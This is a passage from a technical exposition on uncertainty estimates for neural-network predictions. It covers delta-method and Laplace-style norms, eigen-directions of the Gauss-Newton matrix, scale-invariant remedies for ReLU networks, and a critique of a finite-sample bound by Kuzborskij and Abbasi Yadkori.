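The resulting intervals are credible intervals, so a 95% interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the prior and the observed data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, whatever the true parameters are. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the two nearly coincide when the model is correct, the number of parameters is fixed and there is plenty of data.

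Weight decay pulls them apart, and ridge regression shows how. Its posterior variance splits into two pieces:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}x = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\Sigma\,\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}x \;+\; \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{n}x^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-2}x .$$

The first piece is the variance due to label noise, and the other is the squared bias, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior. So the Bayesian formula allows for bias, but only as much as is expected under the prior. In the height and arm-span example, $\lambda=0.1$ corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.32 for each weight. The true weight of 1 was more than three standard deviations out, which is why the wider ridge interval contained the true value only about 70% of the time. If every repetition drew new true weights from the prior, coverage would be 95%.

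A wrong noise model has a similar effect. In the example with uneven noise, a Bayesian who assumes a constant variance of 0.13 and a very flat prior gets a standard error of 0.046 whether the noise is greater at $x=1$ or at $x=2$. The 95% credible interval at $x=2$ then contains the true value in about 88% of repetitions when the noise is greater at $x=2$, and in 99.7% when it is greater at $x=1$. The exact posterior here has the inverse-Hessian variance, not the sandwich that Schmitt and colleagues list as the posterior covariance for a misspecified model. The sandwich describes how the posterior's centre would vary if the noise were redrawn.

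### Earlier uses

Schmitt and colleagues trace the delta method to Lambert in 1765 and Gauss in 1823. Statisticians have long used it for non-linear regression with a few parameters, much as in the exponential example. John Denker and Yann LeCun used an inverse Hessian similarly for neural networks in 1990, shortly before MacKay. Over the following decade, several papers derived intervals for small networks by linearising them.

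Swapping two hidden units of a network changes the parameter vector but not the function, so the data can't determine a unique true $\theta^\star$. The classical theorem does not allow for this. According to *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Hwang and Ding proved in 1997 that the intervals are still asymptotically valid if training converges. The swap leaves the norm unchanged because it reorders the entries of $g(x)$ and the rows and columns of $G$ in the same way.

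Once there is damping, rescaling the weights can change the norm even when the network's function stays the same. The two-parameter network computes the same function at $(2,3)$ and at $(1,6)$. With a single training input at $x=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the squared norm $g^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ at that input is 0.93 for $(2,3)$ and 0.97 for $(1,6)$. Both values approach 1 as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

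*On the validity of using the delta method for calculating the uncertainty* (2023) argues that the delta-method uncertainty of an overparameterised model is at least as large as that of the smallest model that can still describe the true system, so extra parameters should not make the reported widths too narrow. Similarly, adding an irrelevant input to a linear regression never lowers the standard error of a prediction. The paper's argument relies on linearisation and large samples, and it assumes that the model can describe the true system.

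## Which directions the training data determine

A network with more parameters than training examples always has combinations of parameters that the examples don't determine. This makes a particular prediction uncertain only if the prediction depends on those combinations. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori interpret the weighted norm in this way, suggesting that it intuitively captures whether a test input lies in the span of some implicit "features" that the training algorithm has learned. The eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ make this interpretation precise.

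### The norm as a sum over directions

The matrix $G$ has $p$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_p$ of length one. These are the directions in parameter space that $G$ only stretches, and the eigenvalue $s_j\ge 0$ is the stretching factor for $u_j$. It has a concrete meaning:

$$s_j = u_j^\top G\,u_j = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(g(x_i)^\top u_j\bigr)^2 .$$

This is the mean squared rate at which the training predictions change as the parameters move along $u_j$. If $s_j$ is large, a small step along $u_j$ makes the fit much worse, so the data determine the parameters well in that direction. If $s_j=0$, the step does not change any training prediction to first order, and the labels provide no information about the parameters in that direction.

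When $H=G$, the squared inverse-curvature norm is a sum over these directions:

$$g(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^p \frac{\bigl(u_j^\top g(x)\bigr)^2}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

Each numerator measures how much the prediction at $x$ depends on direction $u_j$, and each denominator measures how strongly the data and the damping constrain that direction. In the height and arm-span example, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The input $(1,-1)$ lies along the difference, so its undamped squared norm is $2/0.1 = 20$.

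The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span the same space as the training gradients $g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n)$, and this space has at most $n$ dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, at least 9,000 eigenvalues are therefore zero. A test input $x$ is in the span of the learned features if

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,g(x_i)$$

for some coefficients $c_i$. Any small change of the parameters that leaves all the training predictions alone then leaves the prediction at $x$ alone too.

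An input can be in the span and still have a wide interval. Without damping, the variance of the prediction is $\sigma^2$ times the smallest possible value of $\sum_i c_i^2$. If 25 training inputs have the same gradient as $x$ and the other training gradients don't help to build $g(x)$, the variance is $\sigma^2/25$, as it was for a bin with 25 inputs. If $g(x)$ can be built only as ten times the difference between two similar training gradients, the coefficients are 10 and $-10$ and the variance is $200\sigma^2$.

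### Parameter gradients and last-layer activations

Machine-learning researchers often use "features" to mean only the last-layer activations, the vector $\varphi(x)$ of outputs from the last hidden layer. The final layer of a regression network computes $w^\top\varphi(x)$, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to $w$ is $\varphi(x)$. The activations are therefore one block of the parameter gradient $g(x)$, and the remaining entries are derivatives with respect to the weights of earlier layers.

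Using $\varphi(x)$ alone in the norm takes much less computation than using the full gradient. It amounts to linear regression on the activations, with the earlier layers treated as known exactly. For the same $G$ and damping, the last-layer norm cannot exceed the full-gradient norm, because it leaves out the uncertainty about the earlier layers.

A small network shows how much this can matter. Let

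$$f(x)=w\max(0,\;v_1x_1+v_2x_2),$$

and suppose that every training input is $(1,0)$ and that training ends at $w=v_1=1$ and $v_2=0$. The test input $(1,1)$ produces the same activation as the training inputs, namely 1. But its gradient with respect to $(w,v_1,v_2)$ is $(1,1,1)$, while theirs is $(1,1,0)$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $H=G$, the squared last-layer norm is 0.99 and the squared full-gradient norm is 101. The data never tested the weight $v_2$. Weight decay set it to zero, and the last-layer calculation accepts that zero as a fact. (The full gradient has a blind spot as well, for features that the network never formed at all.)

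The inner product of two parameter gradients,

$$k(x,x')=g(x)^\top g(x'),$$

is the neural tangent kernel. It describes how training on one example affects the prediction at another. A gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ on the squared loss at $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$ by approximately $-\eta\,k(x,x')$ times the error at $x'$. The kernel is a sum of one term for each layer, and the last layer's term is $\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$.

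The squared norm depends on the gradients only through this kernel. If $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$ and $k_x$ is the vector with entries $k(x,x_i)$, then

$$g(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x)=\frac1\lambda\Bigl[k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}k_x\Bigr].$$

Without training data, the squared norm is $k(x,x)/\lambda$. Training inputs reduce it to the extent that their gradients overlap with $g(x)$. If $k(x,x_i)=0$ for every $i$, it stays at $k(x,x)/\lambda$. Williams and colleagues gave the same result for models with fixed features, in which a test point that has zero prior covariance with every training point keeps its prior variance.

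### Two norms that disagree about unseen directions

The sandwich norm and the inverse-curvature norm nearly agree in directions that the data cover well, but they give opposite answers in directions that the data miss. Suppose that $H=G$ and that $g(x)$ has length one and points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$. The squared inverse-curvature norm is then $1/(s+\lambda)$, and the squared sandwich norm is $s/(s+\lambda)^2$. For $\lambda=0.01$:

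| Eigenvalue $s$ | Squared inverse-curvature norm | Squared sandwich norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

As $s$ decreases, the sandwich norm rises until $s=\lambda$ and then falls to zero at $s=0$. It measures only how the prediction responds to label noise. In a direction with $s=0$, weight decay holds the parameters at zero whatever the labels are, so fresh noise doesn't change the prediction, even though the prediction may be badly wrong.

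The gap between the two squared norms is the squared bias that one should expect under the prior. To see this, linearise the network and let $\beta$ be the component of the true parameter vector along the eigenvector. Averaged over the label noise, the fit recovers only $\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\beta$, so the bias is $-\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\beta$. Now give $\beta$ the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2=\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. The expected squared bias is

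$$\frac{\lambda^2}{(s+\lambda)^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

The variance due to noise is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}$, and adding the expected squared bias gives $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{s+\lambda}$. This is the ridge regression identity from the previous section, applied to each direction separately. Noise contributes more than bias where $s>\lambda$ and less where $s<\lambda$.

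The same split appears when we try to build $g(x)$ from the training gradients and allow a remainder:

$$g(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x)=\min_{c}\;\Bigl\{\,n\sum_i c_i^2+\frac1\lambda\Bigl\|g(x)-\sum_i c_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr\|^2\Bigr\}.$$

At the minimum, the coefficient term equals the squared sandwich norm, and the remainder term equals the expected squared bias in units of $\sigma^2/n$. The part of the gradient outside the span can contribute only to the remainder.

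Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori describe their bound as becoming very large when the test input lies far outside the training data. This description fits the inverse-curvature norm, which they use as an upper bound in the linear case. However, the sandwich norm in their theorem is zero if $H=G$ and the gradient lies outside the span. The theorem is still correct, because it bounds only the point variance. But someone who used the sandwich norm alone as a confidence width would get the narrowest intervals for inputs whose predictions the training data do not constrain.

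This derivation is for a linearised network. It treats the gradients as fixed, although training makes them depend on the labels, and it assumes that the true parameters are a typical draw from the prior.

It also assumes that $H=G$. In general $H=G+R$, where $R$ is the residual term, and the gap becomes

$$z^\top(\lambda I+R)\,z,\qquad z=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x).$$

Because $R$ can have negative eigenvalues, the gap can be negative and is no longer an expected squared bias. If $G$ has eigenvalue 1 in some direction and $R$ contributes $-0.5$, the squared inverse-curvature norm at $\lambda=0.01$ is 1.96 and the squared sandwich norm is 3.84. Curvature in $R$ can also constrain a direction in which $G$ is zero. If $H$ and $G$ have different eigenvectors, the sandwich norm can be nonzero even when $g(x)$ has no component in the span, because multiplying $g(x)$ by the inverse Hessian can produce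 one.

*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) gives conditions under which the Hessian, the Fisher information and the covariance of the loss gradients are equal. The model's predicted probabilities must match the actual frequencies, and neither its errors nor its confidence may be correlated with the derivatives of its output. These conditions concern the whole population of inputs, so a close fit to the training set does not show that they hold.

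### Damping as a prior

For a gradient entirely outside the span, the standard error from the inverse-curvature norm is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\|g(x)\|}{\sqrt\lambda}=\tau\,\|g(x)\|.$$

The noise variance and the number of examples cancel, so training affects the width only through $g(x)$. For a given $g(x)$, the width is proportional to $\tau$, the standard deviation assumed for each parameter before any data. A wide interval at such an input is a sensible warning, but its exact length depends on that assumption.

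People usually choose weight decay to help the network predict well on inputs like the training data, but the same value also sets the confidence widths on other inputs. Williams and colleagues objected to the usual prior, which gives all weights the same variance, because changing the type of feature, say from Gaussian bumps to S-shaped curves, also changes the prior covariance between predictions at different inputs. They recommended first deciding what that covariance should be, then choosing a prior on the weights that approximates it. In a linearised network with ordinary weight decay, the covariance is $\tau^2k(x,x')$, which comes from the architecture and the trained weights rather than from a deliberate choice.

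Alternatively, empirical Bayes uses the training data to choose $\tau$, picking the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the training labels provide information only about directions in the span. Using the same $\tau$ outside the span assumes that the parameters there are of similar size.

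### Changes that no input can detect

A zero eigenvalue of $G$ can arise in two ways, and the small network with weights $w$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ contains both. Its eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0. Moving along $(1,-1,0)$ raises $w$ and lowers $v_1$ by the same amount. To first order, this leaves their product unchanged, and so the network's output stays the same on every input. Moving along $(0,0,1)$ changes $v_2$, which affects the output on the test input $(1,1)$ but not on the training inputs.

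$G$ alone does not distinguish $(1,-1,0)$ from $(0,0,1)$, but the test gradient $(1,1,1)$ does. It is perpendicular to the undetectable direction $(1,-1,0)$, which therefore adds nothing to the norm. Its component along $(0,0,1)$ is 1, so that direction adds $1/\lambda=100$. Some methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs keep only the part of the norm that comes from flat directions like these.

Undetectable changes are common in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,\cdot)$. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and constant term by a positive number $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, does not change the function the network computes. Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently, so for every trained ReLU network, infinitely many other weight settings compute the same function.

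The family also explains why random draws of the parameters predicted poorly in the previous section. The equivalent parameter vectors form a curve, such as $\theta_1\theta_2=6$, but a Gaussian spreads its draws along the straight tangent, so they leave the curve. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, identify the general problem that approximate posteriors assign different densities to parameter vectors that represent the same function. They replace the straight-line draws with a random process that follows the curved geometry and report a better posterior fit.

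Linearisation does not cure the other problem from the previous section, that damping makes the norm depend on how the weights are scaled. Take $f(x)=abx$ with a mean squared input of 1. The settings $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are the same function. The gradient at $x=1$ is $(b,a)$, the only non-zero eigenvalue of $G$ is $a^2+b^2$, and the squared norm is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+\lambda}.$$

With damping $\lambda=1$, this is 0.67 for $(1,1)$ and 0.99 for $(10,0.1)$. Rescaling the parameters changes $g(x)$ and $G$ in ways that cancel, as a change of units did in linear regression, but the damping term $\lambda I$ stays the same. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the related argument that the terms of the marginal likelihood are invariant if one transforms the volume measure along with the coordinates, but that the Hessian determinant computed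 by standard software is not.

The discrepancy at $x=1$ is modest because the data cover that input. Outside the span of the data, it can be arbitrarily large. In the network with weights $w$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, changing $w$ from 1 to 10 and $v_1$ from 1 to 0.1 preserves the function but multiplies the derivative with respect to $v_2$ by ten. The squared norm at $(1,1)$ rises from 101 to about 10,000, so the interval becomes about ten times as wide.

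Shoham and colleagues argue that the rescaling objection no longer applies once training uses weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty even though it leaves the fit to the data unchanged. In $f(x)=abx$, the penalty for a given product $ab$ is smallest when $a$ and $b$ have equal size, so $(10,0.1)$ is not a local minimum of the regularised loss and no correct calculation would start from it. They were discussing whether flat minima give better predictions than sharp ones, but the argument applies equally here.

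The answer is sound if training ends at a minimum and the norm uses the same $\lambda$ as training, but neither is guaranteed. Under gradient descent with small steps of size $\eta$, the difference $a^2-b^2$ shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-2\lambda\eta}$ per step, so with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and $\eta=0.01$, reducing an initial imbalance tenfold takes more than a million steps. Without weight decay, the difference hardly shrinks at all. Many users also choose the damping after training, so its value need not be related to the balance of the weights.

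### A scale-invariant remedy

In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) fix the problem by converting every network to a standard member of its family before computing the curvature. They first show that empirical Bayes makes the problem worse, because the prior it selects also depends on the scaling. For the function $c\max(0,ax)$ with positive weights and plentiful data, their formula gives a prior precision ($1/\tau^2$) of about $1/(a^2+c^2)$. The precision is 0.5 at $(a,c)=(1,1)$ and about 0.01 at $(10,0.1)$, a fiftyfold difference even though both settings give the same function.

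Their conversion works on one hidden unit at a time. Let $q_{\text{in}}$ be the length of the unit's incoming weight vector, including the constant term, and $q_{\text{out}}$ the length of its outgoing one. The algorithm rescales the unit until

$$q_{\text{in}}^{\,1-\gamma}=q_{\text{out}}^{\,\gamma}$$

for a chosen number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$ every incoming vector has length one, at $\gamma=1$ every outgoing vector does, and at $\gamma=0.5$ the two lengths are equal. Rescaling one unit disturbs its neighbours in adjacent layers, so the algorithm sweeps through the network repeatedly. In the experiments it always settled within 200 sweeps, although Pal and Rai do not prove that it must. After the conversion, the ordinary prior gives the same widths for every member of the family.

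To test this, they trained a network with two hidden layers on small pictures of clothing and made 20 randomly rescaled copies that computed the same function. With a diagonal approximation to $G$, the standard method selected prior precisions that differed between copies by up to a factor of 4.1, and predicted class probabilities differed by up to 0.26. After conversion, the copies agreed to about one part in a million.

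The random rescaling was severe, so this test does not show how unbalanced trained networks normally are. Two further experiments give mixed evidence on this. On a convolutional network for small photographs, trained three times and not artificially rescaled, the standard method gave an average confidence of 0.53 at an accuracy of 0.77. Conversion raised the confidence to 0.64 and lowered the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 0.25 to 0.13. In the other experiment, Pal and Rai applied the method only to the last layer of three larger networks with normalisation layers. The trained weights were already close to balanced, and conversion changed the predictions very little.

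Conversion makes the width well defined but does not ensure that it is correct. In the previous section's example with $\theta_1\theta_2=6$ and $\lambda=1$, the squared norm is 0.92 if we balance the weights and 0.97 if we set the incoming weight to one. Pal and Rai use the marginal likelihood to choose both $\gamma$ and the prior precision. They also note that their method does not address the wider failure of the usual large-sample theory for such networks, which is the subject of singular learning theory.

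### The effective number of parameters

In linear regression, the squared norm averages $d$ over the training inputs, one unit for each parameter. With damping and $H=G$, the average is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)=\sum_{j=1}^p\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

the effective number of parameters. A direction with $s_j$ much larger than $\lambda$ counts as almost one parameter, a direction with $s_j=\lambda$ counts as half, and a flat direction counts as nothing. Williams and colleagues proved that the average variance at the training inputs is $\sigma^2p_{\text{eff}}/n$. The result covers non-linear networks too, given the Gaussian approximation to the posterior and $G$ in place of $H$.

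Shoham and colleagues call the same expression, with $H$ in place of $G$, the soft rank, because it approaches the rank of $H$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. They credit John Moody with proposing an effective number of parameters of this kind in 1991 for choosing between non-linear models. Under their conditions for the matrices to coincide, they show that the expected gap between test loss and training loss approaches the soft rank divided by $n$. A network can therefore have millions of parameters and a small gap if only a few directions have curvature well above $\lambda$.

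The squared norm at a test input can be compared with the effective number, which is the typical squared norm at a training input. Suppose that $G$ has ten eigenvalues of 1, a hundred of 0.01 and the rest zero. The mean squared length of a training gradient is then the sum of the eigenvalues, 11. The table compares a typical training input with a test input whose gradient has the same squared length but lies entirely outside the span of the training gradients.

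| Damping $\lambda$ | $p_{\text{eff}}$ | Squared norm outside the span | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 110 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 59.9 | 1,100 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 100.9 | 11,000 | 10.4 |

The damping $\lambda$ thus largely determines how much the interval widens away from the data. Two studies of the same network with different damping could reach quite different conclusions about how much the norm grows for unfamiliar inputs, even if they ranked those inputs similarly.

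### Error bars and input density

For models with fixed features, the earlier result of Williams and colleagues supports reading the norm as a measure of how many training inputs lie near $x$, but only where the density is high. Their analysis also shows that a single training point reduces the variance at its own location from the prior value to below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The reduction extends as far as the prior covariance between predictions does. For a linearised network, the neural tangent kernel sets this range.

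With many training points, the argument uses the weights $a_i$ that express the prediction at $x$ as a combination of the training labels. If those weights concentrate in a narrow window around $x$, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\rho(x)\,V(x)},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the density of the training inputs and $V(x)$ is the size of the window. The denominator is roughly the number of training inputs inside the window, so the formula is again the variance of an average. For a Gaussian-shaped window in one dimension, $V(x)$ is about 3.5 times its standard deviation.

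Their experiments agreed with this where data were plentiful. They drew inputs from a density with two peaks, then fitted three models with 16 fixed features to 1,000 points and a network with two hidden units and seven weights to 200 points. For all four models, a plot of one over the variance closely resembled the density. But in sparse regions the approximation failed. The windows there were wide and oscillating, and put their largest weights on labels from distant, well-covered regions. The approximation is most accurate in dense regions, where it matters least because the uncertainty about the model's weights is tiny compared with the label noise.

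For a rigid model, the norm need not be larger where training data are sparser. Suppose we fit a straight line, with a constant term, to inputs of which half are at $-1$ and half at $1$. The undamped squared norm at $x$ is $1+x^2$, which is 2 at either cluster and 1 at the midpoint, where there are no data. The interval is narrowest at the midpoint because data at two ends determine a line best in the middle. If we add a third feature, a bump that equals 1 at the midpoint and 0 at both clusters, the squared norm at the midpoint with $\lambda=0.01$ rises from 0.99 to 101, although the training inputs are the same.

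## A finite-sample bound for trained networks

The widths derived so far depend on linearising the network or on letting the number of examples grow without limit. In a 2025 preprint, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori aim for a bound that requires neither and applies to trained networks and data sets of any size. They bound the point variance, the part of the error that comes from label noise.

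### The setting

The inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are fixed, and the labels are

$$Y_i = f^\star(x_i)+\sigma Z_i ,$$

where $f^\star$ is the true function and the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The network need not be able to represent $f^\star$, because any mismatch counts as bias, which the theorem leaves aside. Training uses squared loss with weight decay and ends at a local minimum $\hat\theta$ of $L_\lambda$. It doesn't matter which local minimum this is or how many parameters the network has. The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of $L_\lambda$ vanishes there:

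$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\bigl(f(x_j;\hat\theta)-Y_j\bigr)\,g(x_j)+\lambda\hat\theta=0 .$$

Gradient descent satisfies this equation in the limit if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough.

### The effect of one label

Suppose the noise $Z_i$ in a single label rises slightly. The old parameters no longer satisfy the equation, so the minimum has to move. Differentiating the equation with respect to $Z_i$ shows how far. The change in the label shifts the left side by $-\frac{\sigma}{n}g(x_i)$, and the movement of the parameters must cancel that shift:

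$$(H+\lambda I)\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial Z_i}=\frac{\sigma}{n}\,g(x_i).$$

Solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule gives the response of the prediction at a test input $x$:

$$\frac{\partial f(x;\hat\theta)}{\partial Z_i}=\frac{\sigma}{n}\;g(x)^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x_i).$$

For an undamped linear model this is $\sigma a_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight that multiplied the noise in the first section. Those weights were constants, but in a network they depend on all the labels, because $g$ and $H$ are evaluated at $\hat\theta$, so we can't just add up variances. The derivative is still exact and doesn't require linearising the network.

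Squaring the $n$ responses and adding them produces the sandwich norm:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\partial f(x;\hat\theta)}{\partial Z_i}\right)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\|g(x)\|_M^2 .$$

The left side is the squared length of the gradient of the prediction with respect to the noise. So $\sigma\|g(x)\|_M/\sqrt n$ is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change when the noise vector moves a small distance.

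### From sensitivity to probability

A smooth function of many independent Gaussian variables stays close to its mean if its gradient is small. Gilles Pisier gave a version of this principle in 1986. If the gradient is never longer than $\ell$, the function deviates from its mean by more than $\pi\ell\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$.

The gradient of a network's prediction has no fixed maximum length. The theorem therefore uses the expected squared length and adds a condition on how far the actual one strays from it. The condition is that $\sigma^2\|g(x)\|_M^2$ minus its mean is sub-gamma with variance factor $v^2$ and scale $c$, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a gamma distribution. In the preprint's form, the theorem then states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

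$$\bigl|f(x;\hat\theta)-\mathbb E f(x;\hat\theta)\bigr|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}\;\mathbb E\|g(x)\|_M^2}\;+\;\frac{v\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}+\tfrac23\,c\ln(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

The preprint also proves a simpler bound that needs no condition on the tails. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of a smooth function of Gaussian variables is at most its expected squared gradient length. Chebyshev's inequality then gives, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

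$$\bigl|f(x;\hat\theta)-\mathbb E f(x;\hat\theta)\bigr|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta n}\,\mathbb E\|g(x)\|_M^2}.$$

Both bounds multiply the same standard error, $\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb E\|g(x)\|_M^2/n}$, by a number that depends on $\delta$:

| Level | Gaussian prediction | Main term of the theorem | Chebyshev bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 4.27 | 4.47 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 5.11 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 6.99 | 100 |

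At the 95% confidence level, the simple bound is nearly as good as the theorem's and has no unknown constants. The theorem's bound is better at very high confidence levels, which matter for covering many inputs at once.

For the exponential curve with 100 observations at $x=1$, the standard error at $x=2$ was 0.033. The delta method then gives a 95% width of 0.065, while the main term of the theorem gives 0.14. The theorem's width is larger because it does not assume that the prediction is approximately Gaussian.

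### A problem with the correction term

The second term of the theorem has the wrong units. The constants $v$ and $c$ describe a squared quantity, so measuring the labels in kilometres instead of metres makes the main term a thousand times smaller and the second term a million times smaller. If the theorem held in every unit, a large enough unit would make the second term negligible compared with the main term for any data set.

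A one-parameter example shows that this can't be right. Let the model predict $\theta$ at $x=1$ and $0.01\,\theta^2$ at $x=2$. Take a single observation at $x=1$ with true value 0 and noise variance 1, and negligible $\lambda$. The fit is $\hat\theta=Z$, so the prediction at $x=2$ is $0.01Z^2$, and the tail condition holds with $v^2=32\times10^{-8}$ and $c=8\times10^{-4}$. For $\delta=10^{-6}$ the bound is 0.18. The prediction deviates from its mean by more than 0.18 with probability $1.3\times10^{-5}$, which is thirteen times the $\delta$ that the theorem allows.

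The error is in the last step of the preprint's proof. The proof applies Pisier's inequality with a free parameter $s$, and $s^2$ multiplies the squared gradient length, so the tail condition should contribute a term in $s^4$. The preprint has $s^2$ there, which is valid only when $s$ is below about 1, but the best choice of $s$ grows like $\sqrt n$. With the error fixed, the correction term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, like the main term, unless $v$ and $c$ also shrink as data accumulate.

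The practical effect is limited, since the example still obeys the bound at $\delta=0.01$ and the Chebyshev version is unaffected at every level. But the correction may not disappear quickly in large samples.

### Ridge regression and large samples

For ridge regression, $g(x)=x$ and $M$ contains no labels, so the squared norm is the same for every draw of the noise. Then $v=c=0$, and only the main term remains. This term is never larger than the same expression with $\|x\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$, the usual norm from linear regression. Because the prediction is exactly Gaussian, 1.96 standard errors are enough at the 95% level, and the general theorem gives a width 2.2 times as large.

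The link to the Fisher information, described earlier, is looser. It holds at the true parameters but not at the fitted ones, and it requires data-dependent damping large enough to outweigh the most negative eigenvalue of the residual term. At the fitted parameters, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori derive a weaker statement from their theorem. If the expected squared norm converges as data accumulate, the deviation almost surely shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

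Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori compare their approach with two ways of making the features independent of the noise. One is to use the neural tangent kernel at the start of training, before any labels have been used. Ordinary kernel regression theory then applies, but it describes a network whose features never change. The other is to split the data, train the network on one half, and fit a linear model to the learned features on the other half. They call this less elegant, but it is well justified because the second half's noise played no part in forming the features, and people often do it in practice with the last layer alone. The drawback is that neither stage uses all the data.

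### Covering many inputs at once

The theorem concerns one test input chosen in advance. Applying it to each of $m$ inputs with $\delta/m$ in place of $\delta$ covers all of them together. The multiplier grows slowly with $m$ because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. At an overall level of 99%, it rises from 5.1 for one input to 7.0 for a hundred and 9.7 for a million.

An infinite set of inputs needs another argument. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori cover the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions with finitely many small balls, apply the theorem at their centres, and bound how much the prediction can change within a ball. The last step uses weight decay, which limits the size of the weights and so the steepness of the network. For a network with $K$ layers, the result replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the theorem by

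$$d\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}+\frac{Kd}{2}\ln\frac{C}{\lambda K}$$

and adds $1/n$ to the bound. Here $C$ is an upper bound on the regularised loss at the start of training.

With $d=10$, $K=2$, $n=1{,}000$, $\lambda=10^{-3}$, $\delta=0.01$ and $C=1$, the multiplier is about 31, six times the value for a single input. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{Kd\ln(1/\lambda)}$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for a linear model. The multiplier does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters, so widening the hidden layers does not directly increase it.

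### What the theorem leaves out

Most seriously, the theorem does not account for bias. A network whose predictions are smooth and stable but wrong has a small point variance, so the theorem gives a narrow interval around a wrong value. As the previous section showed, the sandwich norm can even be zero for inputs whose predictions the data do not constrain.

The theorem also requires the fitted prediction to vary smoothly with the noise. For example, let $f(x;\theta)=\theta^2+(x-1)\theta$, and suppose that 100 labels at $x=1$, with noise $\sigma=0.1$, average 1. Both $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$ reproduce that average. At $x=2$, the first predicts 2 with a standard error of 0.015, and the second predicts 0 with a standard error of 0.005. Each standard error describes small changes in $\theta$ around one minimum. If fresh noise sometimes sent training to the other minimum, the prediction would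 jump by 2 and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also doesn't account for the random starting point, which can lead training to a different minimum even when the labels stay the same.

The smoothness assumption also rules out classification, because one can't differentiate with respect to a label that can only be 0 or 1. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to such labels. For ReLU networks, the loss has kinks where its second derivatives don't exist. A smaller technical problem is that the proof assumes the damped Hessian is invertible at a local minimum, but being at a minimum ensures only that the eigenvalues are nonnegative, so one could be zero.

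Another difficulty is that the theorem uses the expected squared norm over draws of the noise, but a user has only one draw and so substitutes the observed value. This is harmless for the exponential curve, because the norm at $x=2$ changes by only about 1% in either direction over the whole 95% interval for $\theta$. For each large network, whether the substitution is harmless is an open question. In the experiments described below, which used 10,000 training examples in ten dimensions, the average interval length was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.57 across five data sets. Both the inputs and the noise changed between data sets, but the spread is large enough to make one observed norm a doubtful substitute for the expectation.

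The user also needs $\sigma$, $v$ and $c$. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori knew $\sigma$, because they generated the data, and simply set $v=c=1$.

### The experiments

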